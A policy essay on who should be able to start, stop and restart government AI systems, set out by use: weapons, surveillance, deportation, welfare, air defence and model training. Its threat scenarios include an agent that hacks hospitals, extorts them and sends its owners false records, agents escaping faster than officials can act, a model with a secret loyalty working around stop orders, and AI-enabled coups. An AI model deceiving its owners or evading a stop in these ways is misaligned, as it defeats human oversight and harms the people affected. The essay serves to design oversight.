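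In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, retrains it for commercial hacking and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extort money while sending its owners false records. The AI Kill Switch Act would be of little use here. The firm that runs the agent is probably too small for the bill to cover, and so is a landlord that only rents out space and power. The original developer is probably large enough, but it couldn't obey an order because its licence gives it no control over the retrained agent.

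Perez would require a working stop mechanism at every point where an agent can be halted, and would give the government emergency authority over the infrastructure as well as the developer. Officials and independent evaluators would also have a right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. These powers would give the government more ways to stop a dangerous agent, but also more ways to make a damaging mistake. For example, shutting down a data centre also stops the work of all its other customers, which may include hospitals.

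Feldgoise and colleagues therefore recommend using the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can close the account or block the address. An agent that has escaped without its owner's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Before choosing, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls each possible stop, how to reach them, and how to check that the stop has worked. Someone has to compile the contact list before the emergency.

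The order of 12 June was too broad by this test. Fable's safeguards already passed suspicious requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic might have been able to send that model all requests to find software flaws until the new classifier was ready. Users would have lost one of Fable's abilities for two or three weeks instead of the whole model. Anthropic might not have been able to arrange this in 90 minutes, which is a reason to prepare partial stops in advance.

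Closing a single account, the narrowest measure, is a poor first choice when nobody knows how far an agent has spread. It may warn the agent, and an agent that can move to other machines faster than officials can find it may escape before they try anything else. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is also unlikely to work against such an agent. Cutting the power is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on machines that investigators can identify, when an hour's delay would do serious harm but the agent cannot move elsewhere.

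## Which thresholds suit which government uses of AI

A welfare office, a police force and an air defence battery could all use the same AI model, but stopping it would have different effects. Claimants might miss rent payments, the police might lose sight of a suspect, and a missile might get through. A government therefore has to choose thresholds for each use of a model rather than once for the model. Five questions help with the choice, and the answers differ greatly among the earlier cases.

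| Case | Is stopping safe? | Can anyone undo the action? | Can anyone undo a stop? | How fast does harm grow? | Who gains from a wrongful stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Usually | No, if it injures someone | Yes, in minutes | In seconds | Pranksters |
| Refinery | Only in the right order | No, if it explodes | Yes, but restarting is dangerous | In minutes | Hackers, hostile states |
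| Nuclear launch | Yes, in peacetime | No | Yes, unless an attack is under way | In seconds | An attacker |
| Artillery | Usually | No | Yes, in minutes | In seconds | The enemy |
| Missile defence | Not during an attack | No | No, once a missile lands | In seconds | The attacker |
| Polish parliament | Not while neighbours were arming | Yes, by a later law | Only at the next session | Over years | Magnates, foreign governments |
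| Blockchain withdrawals | Usually | Rarely | Yes, when the pause ends | In minutes | Few people |
| Police face matching | Usually | Partly | Yes, unless the suspect has gone | In minutes | The wanted person |
| Public AI model | Depends on who relies on it | Partly | Yes, in days or weeks | Hard to predict | Competitors |

An action that nobody can undo needs a high start threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly recommends stronger authorisation for more consequential actions, with fewer ways for the checks to fail together. It also makes allowance for urgency and the harm that delay can do. A stop that is safe and easy to undo should need only one person. If stopping is dangerous, the designer should look for a more limited stop before raising the threshold. If an enemy or a criminal would gain from a wrongful stop, the system has to check who is ordering it and limit how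 long it lasts.

The faster a system does harm, the more harm results from waiting for a second signature to stop it. Suppose a system needs stopping *N* times a year, does harm *h* per hour until it is stopped, and takes *d* hours longer to stop when two people must agree. If the second signature prevents *W* wrongful stops a year, each of which would do harm *C*, it is worth requiring only when *W* × *C* is greater than *N* × *h* × *d*. With two needed stops a year and a half-hour delay each time, the system does one extra hour of harm a year. In that hour, software that sends out mistaken debt letters would send a few hundred, which the agency can withdraw, while a hospital could lose its records to AI agents loose in its network.

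### Lethal force and offensive cyber operations

The worst wrongful start is an attack that kills civilians, or one that a nuclear power mistakes for the beginning of a war. The worst failure to stop is an attack that spreads. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It copied itself into companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and nobody could recall it. The worst wrongful stop leaves soldiers under attack without support, or reveals a half-finished cyber operation to its target.

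The approvers should check different things. For a planned strike or a small cyber operation, three would be enough: the responsible commander, a legal adviser, and an intelligence officer who has confirmed the target from a source the AI didn't use. Troops under fire can't wait for a lawyer, so a commander and the person controlling the strike should be enough. An operation that could provoke another state should need approval from five of seven senior officials.

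One person should be able to stop any of these attacks, since armed forces can usually attack again later. As in close air support, an abort should end only the current attack, and the next one should need the same approvals. In a cyber operation lasting weeks, one official should be able to stop it for a day, and extending the stop should take three officials. AI agents that lose contact should finish any steps needed to leave other people's systems working, then halt.

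Many failures of AI agents build up through small steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. Such a monitor could pause the agents and alert an official, who would have time to review their actions.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which a model's output never directly triggers force, and ambiguous or high-consequence cases automatically go to more senior reviewers. This suits lists of targets, which a person has time to read, but applying it to every weapon would forbid defences that have to fire within seconds.

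The government also needs its own way to stop a model. In March 2026 the Pentagon told a court that Anthropic might disable its model during a war if the company thought the armed forces had crossed its "red lines", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic answered the following month that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed and can't see what they are doing, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. If Anthropic is right, it can't sabotage an operation, but it also can't help an officer who discovers that the model is choosing the wrong targets.

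### Surveillance and identification

The worst wrongful start is a government using its cameras to watch journalists and political opponents. The worst missed stop is a search that continues after the reason for it is gone. The people under surveillance usually don't know about it, so they can't complain, and the officers who do know may have little reason to end it. A wrongful stop can make police lose track of a kidnapped child, and a suspect could benefit if a friend in the control room stopped the search.

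The agency and a judge should both have to approve an AI search, for a few days at a time. Because the people it harms can't object, the search should end automatically unless the judge renews it. Any reviewer or inspector should be able to stop it alone. A judge should then review the stop by the next day, or within an hour when someone's life is in danger. After a technical fault, the search should resume only when a technician has repaired the fault and an official outside the investigation agrees. After a legal objection, the judge should decide whether it resumes.

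An agency ordered to stop using one surveillance system may be able to continue the surveillance by other means. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a framework for analysing who controls a high-risk automated system, counts a veto only for the paths to an action that it covers. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company. Several federal agencies then bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A stop order should therefore name both the system the agency may no longer use and the person it may no longer track.

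### Arrests, deportations and other coercive decisions

Deportation has the largest gap between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of waiting. Deporting someone a month late does little harm in most cases, but a person wrongly sent to a dangerous country may be dead before anyone discovers the mistake. The harms are less one-sided for arrests, because someone wrongly arrested can lose a job, while wrongly halting an arrest can leave a violent man at home with the person he has threatened. In both cases, the worst failure to stop is leaving a faulty tool running, because it keeps producing the same mistake.

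Two approvals help little when they rest on the same evidence. In 2014 Britain's Home Office began cancelling the visas of foreign students after ETS, an American testing company, reported that many had sent stand-ins to an English speaking test. ETS's software compared voice recordings, and two trained listeners had to agree before the company declared a test invalid. ETS declared 58 per cent of the British tests invalid and another 39 per cent questionable. The National Audit Office found in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that the Home Office had lacked the expertise to check these results. Cheating had been widespread, but thousands of people later won their appeals, and by then the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 people.

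Both listeners worked for the accuser and heard the same recordings. An interview would have given officials some evidence of their own, though a fluent speaker might still have cheated. So a coercive decision based on an AI system's output should need two officials, at least one of whom has evidence from another source. Deportation should also need a judge if the person contests it.

One official or judge should be able to halt action against a particular person. A halt to a deportation should last until a hearing, and a halt to an arrest should last a few hours while a second officer reviews the evidence. If nobody decides, the state should not act and should release anyone already in custody. American law already has a version of this default, since police who arrest someone without a warrant must normally get a judge to confirm the grounds within 48 hours.

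The officials who approve each decision may have less power than whoever adjusts the software. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program to assess whether to detain people while their cases continue. In 2017 the agency removed the program's option to recommend release. In New York, the share of people rated low risk who were released fell from about 47 per cent to 3 per cent, according to a lawsuit by the New York Civil Liberties Union. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* calls the power to change such settings policy-update authority. The start threshold for using this authority should be at least as high as the threshold for the decisions it affects, because one adjustment can alter thousands of them.

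### Welfare payments

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people the government believed it had overpaid. Their benefits had depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme's software took a year's income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would spread those earnings over the whole year and treat A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits as undeclared income. The student then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years before.

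The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that raising debts from averaged income alone didn't fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that one such debt had no legal basis, and several similar rulings followed. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It stopped using this method only in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. By then it had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people.

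Perez distinguishes between revisiting one decision and halting the model. Halting is the right step when a model keeps making the same error. Carney could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but could not halt the software that was producing other people's debts. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, so individual appeals could never have caught up.

An official who wanted to stop Robodebt could have switched off the averaging, suspended the collection of debts, or suspended benefit payments. The first two would have been safe and easy to undo. Switching off the averaging for four weeks would have prevented up to 80,000 letters, and if the scheme had been sound, the government would only have collected the money a month later. Suspending payments would have been neither safe nor easy to undo, because four weeks without them would have cost each claimant two fortnights'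 income, which may be the difference between paying the rent and losing a home.

Any one of the tribunal, the ombudsman and the department's senior lawyer should therefore be able to stop the averaging, the collection or both. A halt should last four weeks unless a court or a majority of the three extends it. Starting or restarting such a scheme should require approval from the head of the department, an outside lawyer and an outside tester who has tried the software on real cases. Cutting off a person's existing payments should require approval from two officials and advance notice. If the software fails or nobody answers, the payments should continue at the last amount a human approved.

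Fraudsters gain from that default. Suppose 100,000 people each receive A$700 a fortnight and 2 per cent of the claims are fraudulent. Continuing all the payments for a fortnight loses A$1.4 million to fraud, while stopping them all keeps A$68.6 million from people who are entitled to it. Organised fraud can push the fraudulent share much higher within days, but it mostly comes through new claims and changes of bank account. One official could be allowed to freeze those for a few days while everyone else is still paid.

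### Air defence, power grids and emergency dispatch

These systems protect people only while they are running. The worst wrongful stop leaves a city undefended during an attack, and a hostile state would pay a great deal to bring about such a stop. The worst wrongful start hands control to an AI system that isn't ready. The worst missed stop leaves an AI system in control after it has begun shooting down friendly aircraft or sending ambulances to the wrong places.

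These systems should have separate rules for stopping the AI and for stopping the protection it provides. One person on duty should be able to take control away from the AI, but handing it back should take two. For the protection, the rule suggested for missile batteries also suits the other systems. One person can stop the system from acting against a single aircraft or substation, but halting all protection takes two people or a higher commander. One person should be enough to restore it. If nobody responds, the protection should continue in a simpler mode that doesn't depend on the AI.

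Sometimes a partial stop saves the rest of the system. In February 2021, the Texas power grid came within about five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks, according to its operator. The operator prevented it by ordering power cuts that affected millions of people. An AI system that controls a grid needs permission to cut off some customers within seconds. If several people had been required to approve every cut in Texas, the whole state would have lost power.

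Returning control to people works only if they can still do the job. On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began using new software to choose which ambulance to send. The software lost track of vehicles, calls piled up, and the next day managers went back to a partly manual method. On 4 November the software froze and its backup failed too. Staff took over with paper and voice calls, which they had used only days before. A control room that had relied on AI for ten years might have nobody who remembered how to work without it. Regular drills, such as one shift a month without the AI, would show whether the fallback works.

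A stop order also needs proof of who sent it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. In an air defence battery, the same weakness would let an enemy switch off the radar with a message. Checking the sender has to take a second or two at most, and it shouldn't depend on the AI that the officer is trying to stop.

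### Training or deploying a powerful model

If a government trains a model that escapes its control, nobody may be able to undo the result. A mistaken pause in training wastes some time and leaves computers idle, though it would also benefit a rival state. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a government project would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, but it sets a much higher threshold for continuing. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the start of training, each move to a new stage, the first use of the model inside the project, and each new permission the model receives. Before each approval, the technical team would have to document a case that going ahead was safe, and the project would wait if it couldn't.

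Limiting a junior employee's stop to one hour greatly reduces the time lost to mistaken halts. Suppose 200 staff each cause one mistaken halt every two years. If each halt lasts an hour, the project loses 100 hours a year, or about 1 per cent of its time. If each lasted a week, the project would lose 100 weeks a year and training would never finish.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that one designated person carry out every halt and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The President could also order a halt, but only through that person, because the computers would have no outside connection. The isolation is sensible, but relying on one person is risky. If that person is out of reach one time in twenty, a halt is impossible just as often. If three people were on duty in separate places and any of them could carry out the halt, all three would be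 out of reach about one time in 8,000.

Five of seven board members should therefore have to approve training, deployment and any restart. If the board can't agree, training should stay paused. Once agencies depend on a model, one official should still be able to withdraw it for up to a week without the board's agreement, but its users should go back to an earlier version instead of losing the service.

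| Use | Start threshold | Stop threshold | Restart threshold | How long one person's stop lasts | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force and cyber attacks | Three; two under fire; five of seven for a major operation | One | Same as the start | The current attack, or a day in a long operation | Reach a safe state, then halt |
| Surveillance | The agency and a judge | One | A technician and an outside official, or a judge | Until a judge reviews it, by the next day | The search ends |
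| Arrests and deportations | Two, one with separate evidence; also a judge for contested deportations | One | Same as the start | Hours for an arrest; until a hearing for a deportation | No action, and release from custody |
| Welfare: debt software | Three, two from outside the department | One | Same as the start | Four weeks | Collection stops |
| Welfare: payments | Existing rules on eligibility | Two, with notice | One | Not allowed, except for new claims and changed bank details | Payments continue |
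| Continuous protection | Two to give the AI control | One to remove the AI or spare one target; two to halt the protection | One for the protection; two for the AI | Until two people reinstate the AI | Protection continues without the AI |
| Training a model | Five of seven | One | Five of seven | An hour, then senior approval | Training stays paused |
| Deploying a model | Five of seven | One | Five of seven, or expiry | A week | Users keep the earlier version |

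The numbers are judgements, and an agency with more reliable staff or faster reviewers could reasonably choose different ones. The differences between the rows matter more. The stop threshold is one person in almost every row, and it is higher only where stopping would cut off something people need hour to hour.

### How an easy stop could hinder a coup

The table assumes that the people at the top of the government are honest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what happens if they aren't. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse, stall or warn others. Capable AI could do their work, so that their help is no longer needed. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a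 model that the whole government then uses. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the coup, hack its opponents and devise new weapons.

Armed forces may remove the people who could refuse to take part in a coup, even if no one is planning one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will replace human operators because AI is faster and perhaps cheaper, and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It suggests that countries might be safer if each insisted that its adversaries keep people in control.

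Letting any one person stop an AI action restores some of the power to refuse orders. Suppose fifty technicians maintain a force of armed drones. Any one technician can ground the force, and each has a one in ten chance of doing so if it is ordered to attack the parliament. The chance that at least one will is 99.5 per cent. A careful plotter would first replace the technicians with five loyalists. If each loyalist has a one in a hundred chance of grounding the force, the chance that at least one will falls to 5 per cent. The law should therefore set a minimum number of people who can stop the action and prevent one leader from choosing them all.

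The stop works best against systems openly loyal to a leader. A model with a secret loyalty might ignore or work around a stop order, so the technicians need a control that the model can't reach, such as one that cuts the drones' communications. If a group has exclusive access to powerful AI, people who don't know the systems exist can't use a stop against them.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He could do that alone, but the constitution obliges the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Soldiers entered the building, but 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed him from office in April 2025, gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones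 ordered to guard the doors would have carried out their orders fully unless someone was able to switch them off.

### Stopping as a way to seize power

Yoon's decree also banned the Assembly's activities, and he sent troops to the National Election Commission. A plotter often needs to halt something, such as a vote count, a court's hearings, broadcasts, or the air defences of units that stay loyal to the constitution. If every government system had a stop threshold of one, a president with a single ally in the election office could freeze the count on election night.

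An election system needs protection against the count being stopped. One official might be allowed to halt a counting program for an hour if it is clearly making mistakes, but people should go on counting the paper ballots by hand. Halting the count itself should require a court order or joint action by officials from rival parties. Similarly, a commander in the capital shouldn't be able to switch off all of the loyal forces' defences with one message.

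The choice of holders matters as much as their number. Suppose the president appoints four of seven holders, the legislature two and the courts one, and the president's four do as he asks. He can't take away the power to stop an action, because any one of the other three can use it. But if four holders can extend a stop indefinitely, he can halt any action for as long as he likes. Requiring five holders for an extension, a start or an override means he needs the support of at least one he didn't appoint. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a working model for such appointments, the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the Senate must confirm, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

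Rules on appointing officials help little if the president can dismiss those officials. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an inspector general could audit the government's AI project, but that official would be just as exposed to dismissal.

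A rule about vacancies could discourage a president from dismissing seat holders to escape a veto. If fewer than five of the seven seats were filled, the agency could not begin new surveillance, arrests or attacks based on AI, so a president who dismissed the holders would lose the power he wanted to use. For elections and air defences, however, vacancies must never halt operations, because a president could then freeze a vote count by dismissing the people who oversee it.

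Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose giving people outside the state a veto over surveillance systems. Civil rights advocates, members of surveilled communities and technical experts would share binding authority. They could use the veto only in cases defined beforehand, such as the targeting of marginalised groups, and would decide collectively, with provision for appeals and protection from retaliation. In the paper's model of a chain of six institutions, enforceable responsibility falls to 0.95⁵ ÷ 6, or 13 per cent, because each institution can blame the others. A veto raises it to 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the group holding the veto.

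Outside holders suit surveillance programmes and debt schemes, where a decision can wait a day. They don't suit a strike that will be over in a minute, because they would have to sit in the command post with access to secret intelligence. For such a strike, the best protection is a later review that the commander can't prevent.

Reviewers need a record of each stop, but someone who stops a system should be able to act first and write down the reason within an hour, since filling in a form beforehand would delay an urgent stop. Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop AI systems expire after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary, and that the orders state who may certify that the conditions for restarting have been met. Reviewers should also examine stop requests that officials refused. If they examine only the stops, officials will learn that doing nothing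 is safer for their careers.

A government that can run its services without AI is harder to seize, and its AI is easier to stop. A leader who has replaced the whole payments staff with AI can truthfully say that switching it off would leave pensioners without money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing over tasks doesn't by itself disempower people who keep real decision rights and the ability to replace the system. Keeping enough trained staff to replace it is expensive and will look wasteful in most years.

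### One rule for everything

A much simpler policy would let any official involved stop any government AI system at any time. Officials don't have time to consult a table with eight rows when a drone is flying towards a school. Someone who moves from the welfare office to the police would already know the rule, and would not hesitate for fear of lacking the authority. The riders at Davis station walked past a stop button they could have pressed, and a complicated rule would make that kind of failure more common. Exceptions also invite abuse, since an interior ministry that disliked the rule for surveillance could relabel its cameras as continuous protection.

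These are good reasons to keep the order simple, but the same order can have different effects in different systems. Toyota lets anyone on its assembly lines pull a cord when something looks wrong, and its engineers have decided in advance what happens next. A government could likewise give every official one command, "stop", and have designers decide how each system responds, so that officials have nothing to look up. The debt software would halt while the benefits still went out. The air defence battery would hold its fire at one aircraft, the dispatch software would hand the calls to people, and the training run would save its work and pause.

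The relabelling problem remains, so the agency that runs a system shouldn't decide which kind of system it is. A legislature or a court could decide that before the agency switches the system on. Some officials will also press "stop" expecting everything to shut down, and find that a missile battery is still firing at other targets. They need to know beforehand that this can happen and whom to call if the whole battery has to stop.
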